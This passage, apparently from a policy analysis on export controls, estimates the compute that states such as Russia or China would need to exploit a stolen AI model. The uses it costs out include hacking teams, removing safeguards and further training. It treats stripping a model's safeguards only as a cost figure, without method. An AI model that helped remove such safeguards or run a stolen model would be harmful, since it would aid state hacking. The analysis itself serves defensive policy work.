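| Hacking or intelligence team | 40 to 400 | 1 to 7% | 0.1 to 1% |
| Removing safeguards | 20 to 2,000 | 0.4 to 35% | 0.1 to 7% |
| Adding abilities in a month | 11,000 to 110,000 | 2 to 19 times the total | 0.4 to 4 times |
| Chatbot for 100 million users | 17,000 to 700,000 | 3 to 120 times | 0.6 to 23 times |
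| AI research with 10,000 agents | 100,000 to 130,000 | 18 to 23 times | 3 to 4 times |

Russia has enough compute to run a hacking team on either estimate of its chip stock. Heavy further training to add abilities to the larger model would occupy every chip in the country for 19 months on T1's estimate, almost twice as long as the longest exploitation window. On the higher estimate it would take nearly four months, but only if banks, cloud companies, the state and the armed forces all gave up their chips and somebody linked them together. Russia could add abilities to a model the size of Mistral Large 4 on the higher estimate, but this would use more than a third of its compute for a month.

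Tighter controls would change little. If Russia smuggles in 80 to 2,000 H100e a year and new enforcement halves that rate after six months, Russia would lose 20 to 500 H100e in the first year, not counting any it replaces. That could matter to a Russian company waiting for servers, but it would not prevent the state from using a stolen model for hacking. Russia would lack the computing power for the larger uses even if the enforcement failed.

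The same reasoning applies more strongly to Iran and North Korea if, as seems likely, they have fewer chips than Russia. The embargo already denies them national deployment and heavy training, and keeping it in force matters far more than adding to it. Shreya alone delivered at least four times as many H100e in five months as Russia's whole grey market now seems to supply in a year.

### When one state steals and another supplies the compute

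A small state could get round its shortage of computing power by taking a stolen model to China. Lending it 11,000 H100e for a month would use less than 0.4 per cent of the compute inside China, and lending 400 for a hacking team would be too little to notice. China could spare these amounts under any plausible controls, so the only leverage is to penalise the lending.

The full package of controls would cost China about 500,000 H100e in its first year, far more than it would be lending. But Washington would have to establish both that Russia, say, stole the model and that China knowingly helped to run it. Suppose the chance of proving the first is 50 per cent, and the chance of then proving the second is 30 per cent. If proof raises the chance of tighter controls from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected penalty is

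$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times (0.6 - 0.4) \times 500{,}000 = 15{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

This is a small deterrent if Beijing wants the model for itself. China could ask for a copy of the weights as payment, or a Chinese provider hosting them could take one. The estimate for China would then apply, with the window shortened by the time spent bargaining. This also gives the thief reason to hesitate, since it would be giving away its advantage to a much stronger AI power. Russia, which can run a small team at home, would gain little from the exchange unless it wanted further training or mass deployment.

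A private Chinese cloud company might also host the model without knowing what it was. Threatening Beijing would then do little good, at least until someone told the company what it was hosting. Washington could privately give Beijing the company's name and the evidence before imposing a penalty, though this might reveal how it had traced the model.

The United States has more leverage over suppliers outside China. Freedom Holding plans a $2 billion computing centre in Kazakhstan, and its first order covers only part of the project. It needs Nvidia's continued cooperation to finish, so losing later deliveries could cost it far more than a Russian tenant would pay. Malaysia's trade minister has told data-centre operators that they must follow American rules on American chips to stay in business there. An Indian trading company with one lucrative Russian customer has less to lose, and its owners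 can start another company.
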